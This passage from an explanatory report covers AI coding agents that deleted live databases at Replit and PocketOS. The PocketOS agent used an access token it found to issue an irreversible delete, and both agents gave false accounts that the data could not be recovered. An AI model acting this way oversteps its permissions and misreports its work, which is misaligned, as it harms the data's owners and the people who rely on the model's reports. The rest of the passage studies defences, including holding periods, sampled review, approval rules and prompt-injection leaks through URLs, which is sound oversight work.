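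Fortune (2025) reported Lemkin's view that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quoted what appears to be Replit's documentation, which lists database changes as covered by a rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund.

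Both the customer and the company that hosted its data have given accounts of the second case. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, found an access token on the computer and sent a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the data.

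PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of the company's database in a post that Readwise reproduces. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the AI agent's command deleted both. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Railway still had no answer about recovery. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that staff and customers meanwhile rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

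When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only a test environment. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the reply, which describes deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". But Railway recovered the database, and its head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, wrote that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery.

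The agent's mistake is easier to understand here than in the Replit case. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. PocketOS could not reverse the deletion without Railway's help, which made it hard to recover from on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. Despite the recovery, customers lost days to emergency work.

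Both agents wrongly described lost data as beyond recovery. A user who believed them might have stopped looking or overwritten the remaining copies. After a deletion, an organisation should therefore check its backups and call the hosting company, whatever the agent says. But it can't count on recovering the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that could not air after an agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped it.

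### A refusal at the benefits office

Suppose the taxi driver receives a provisional 400 euros a month while the office considers her application, and the next payment is due on Tuesday. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the agent refuses the application because the prompt lacks the sentence on business expenses. The office holds refusal letters for 48 hours before sending them, but not notices to landlords, because an engineer classified those as routine updates. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, a caseworker notices the mistake.

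| Effect | What the caseworker can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The case file reads "refused" | Restore the old status from the log, without touching later entries | Nothing, if no outsider has seen it |
| The letter is waiting in the outbox | Delete it | Nothing, since the driver never received it |
| Tuesday's payment did not go out | Pay the 400 euros now, and any bank charge for a missed bill | At least a day without the money |
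| The landlord has the notice | Send a correction | The landlord knows about her application and may have acted on the notice |

An hour later, the letter would have left the building and a correction would have been the only remedy for that too.

The office could also have delayed the order to stop the payment. The driver would then have received her money on Tuesday, but if the refusal had been right, the office would have had to reclaim 400 euros from someone who might already have spent it. The choice depends on who can better bear a mistake, and the office can wait for 400 euros more easily than a driver whose rent is due.

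A holding period only helps if somebody finds the fault before it ends. If the shortened prompt causes 68 wrong refusals a month and nobody notices for 20 days, the agent will have made about 45. With a two-day hold, only the last four or five are still in the outbox. If a fault produces errors at a steady rate and someone notices after *D* days, a hold of *h* days stops a share *h/D* of them, which here is 2/20, or 10 per cent.

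The office can do better by using the 48 hours to check files. At 20 minutes each, checking all 3,000 refusals a month would take 1,000 hours. Checking 300 at random would take 100 hours and cover about 7 of the 68 errors. If the office already suspects a problem with self-employed applicants, and 200 of the refusals concern them, checking only those would take 67 hours and cover all 68 errors.

Holding decisions for 48 hours also delays people whom the check doesn't help. A driver whose wrong refusal slips through learns about it two days later and can only appeal then. If the deadline for appeals runs from the date on the letter, she also loses two days to prepare, so the office should date each letter on the day it leaves. Holding grants would be worse, because with 5,000 grants a month it would add 10,000 days of waiting a month, mostly for people entitled to the money. The office could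 reasonably pay grants at once and hold only refusals.

### Whether an undo button can replace prior review

Patil and colleagues' case for checking afterwards is strong for work that stays inside an organisation. If an agent reorganises the office's policy manual and the software keeps every version, a person can review the result and reject it, and no applicant is worse off. Asking for permission at every step can overload the people who give it. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded attack-free agent runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, an office with 300 applications a day would face more than 470 requests. A caseworker who spent a minute on each would need nearly eight hours, and would probably soon approve them without reading.

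Even so, the argument does not apply to the driver's refusal. In GoEX's main example, an assistant sends an email for its user, who can judge the result and has good reason to complain if it is wrong. At the benefits office, the staff can undo the refusal, but the driver is the one harmed, and she may never learn that there was anything to undo. Patil and colleagues accept that checking the process first may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

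Reversible design also depends on a review, before the agent acts, of which actions can be undone. The 300 messages that escaped from Atomix show what happens when that review is wrong. Mistakes are less obvious when an action looks like harmless reading. Waghmare and Sufi found that an agent visiting a web page can reveal private data in the address it requests. Their rules required approval in all 29 of the attacks they could trace to a particular action when they treated such visits as possible disclosures, but covered only 18 when they treated the visits as ordinary reading.

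Reviewing an action beforehand does not guarantee that mistakes are caught either. A caseworker who sees only "Notify landlord: approve?" has no basis for refusing. She needs the notice, the driver's accounts and enough time to compare them.

The office can keep the number of such approvals small by waiting to tell the landlord about a refusal until the driver has had her chance to appeal. A caseworker can then correct most of the mistakes the driver reports before the landlord hears about them. If a landlord needs an answer sooner, a caseworker can approve that one notice after checking the accounts.
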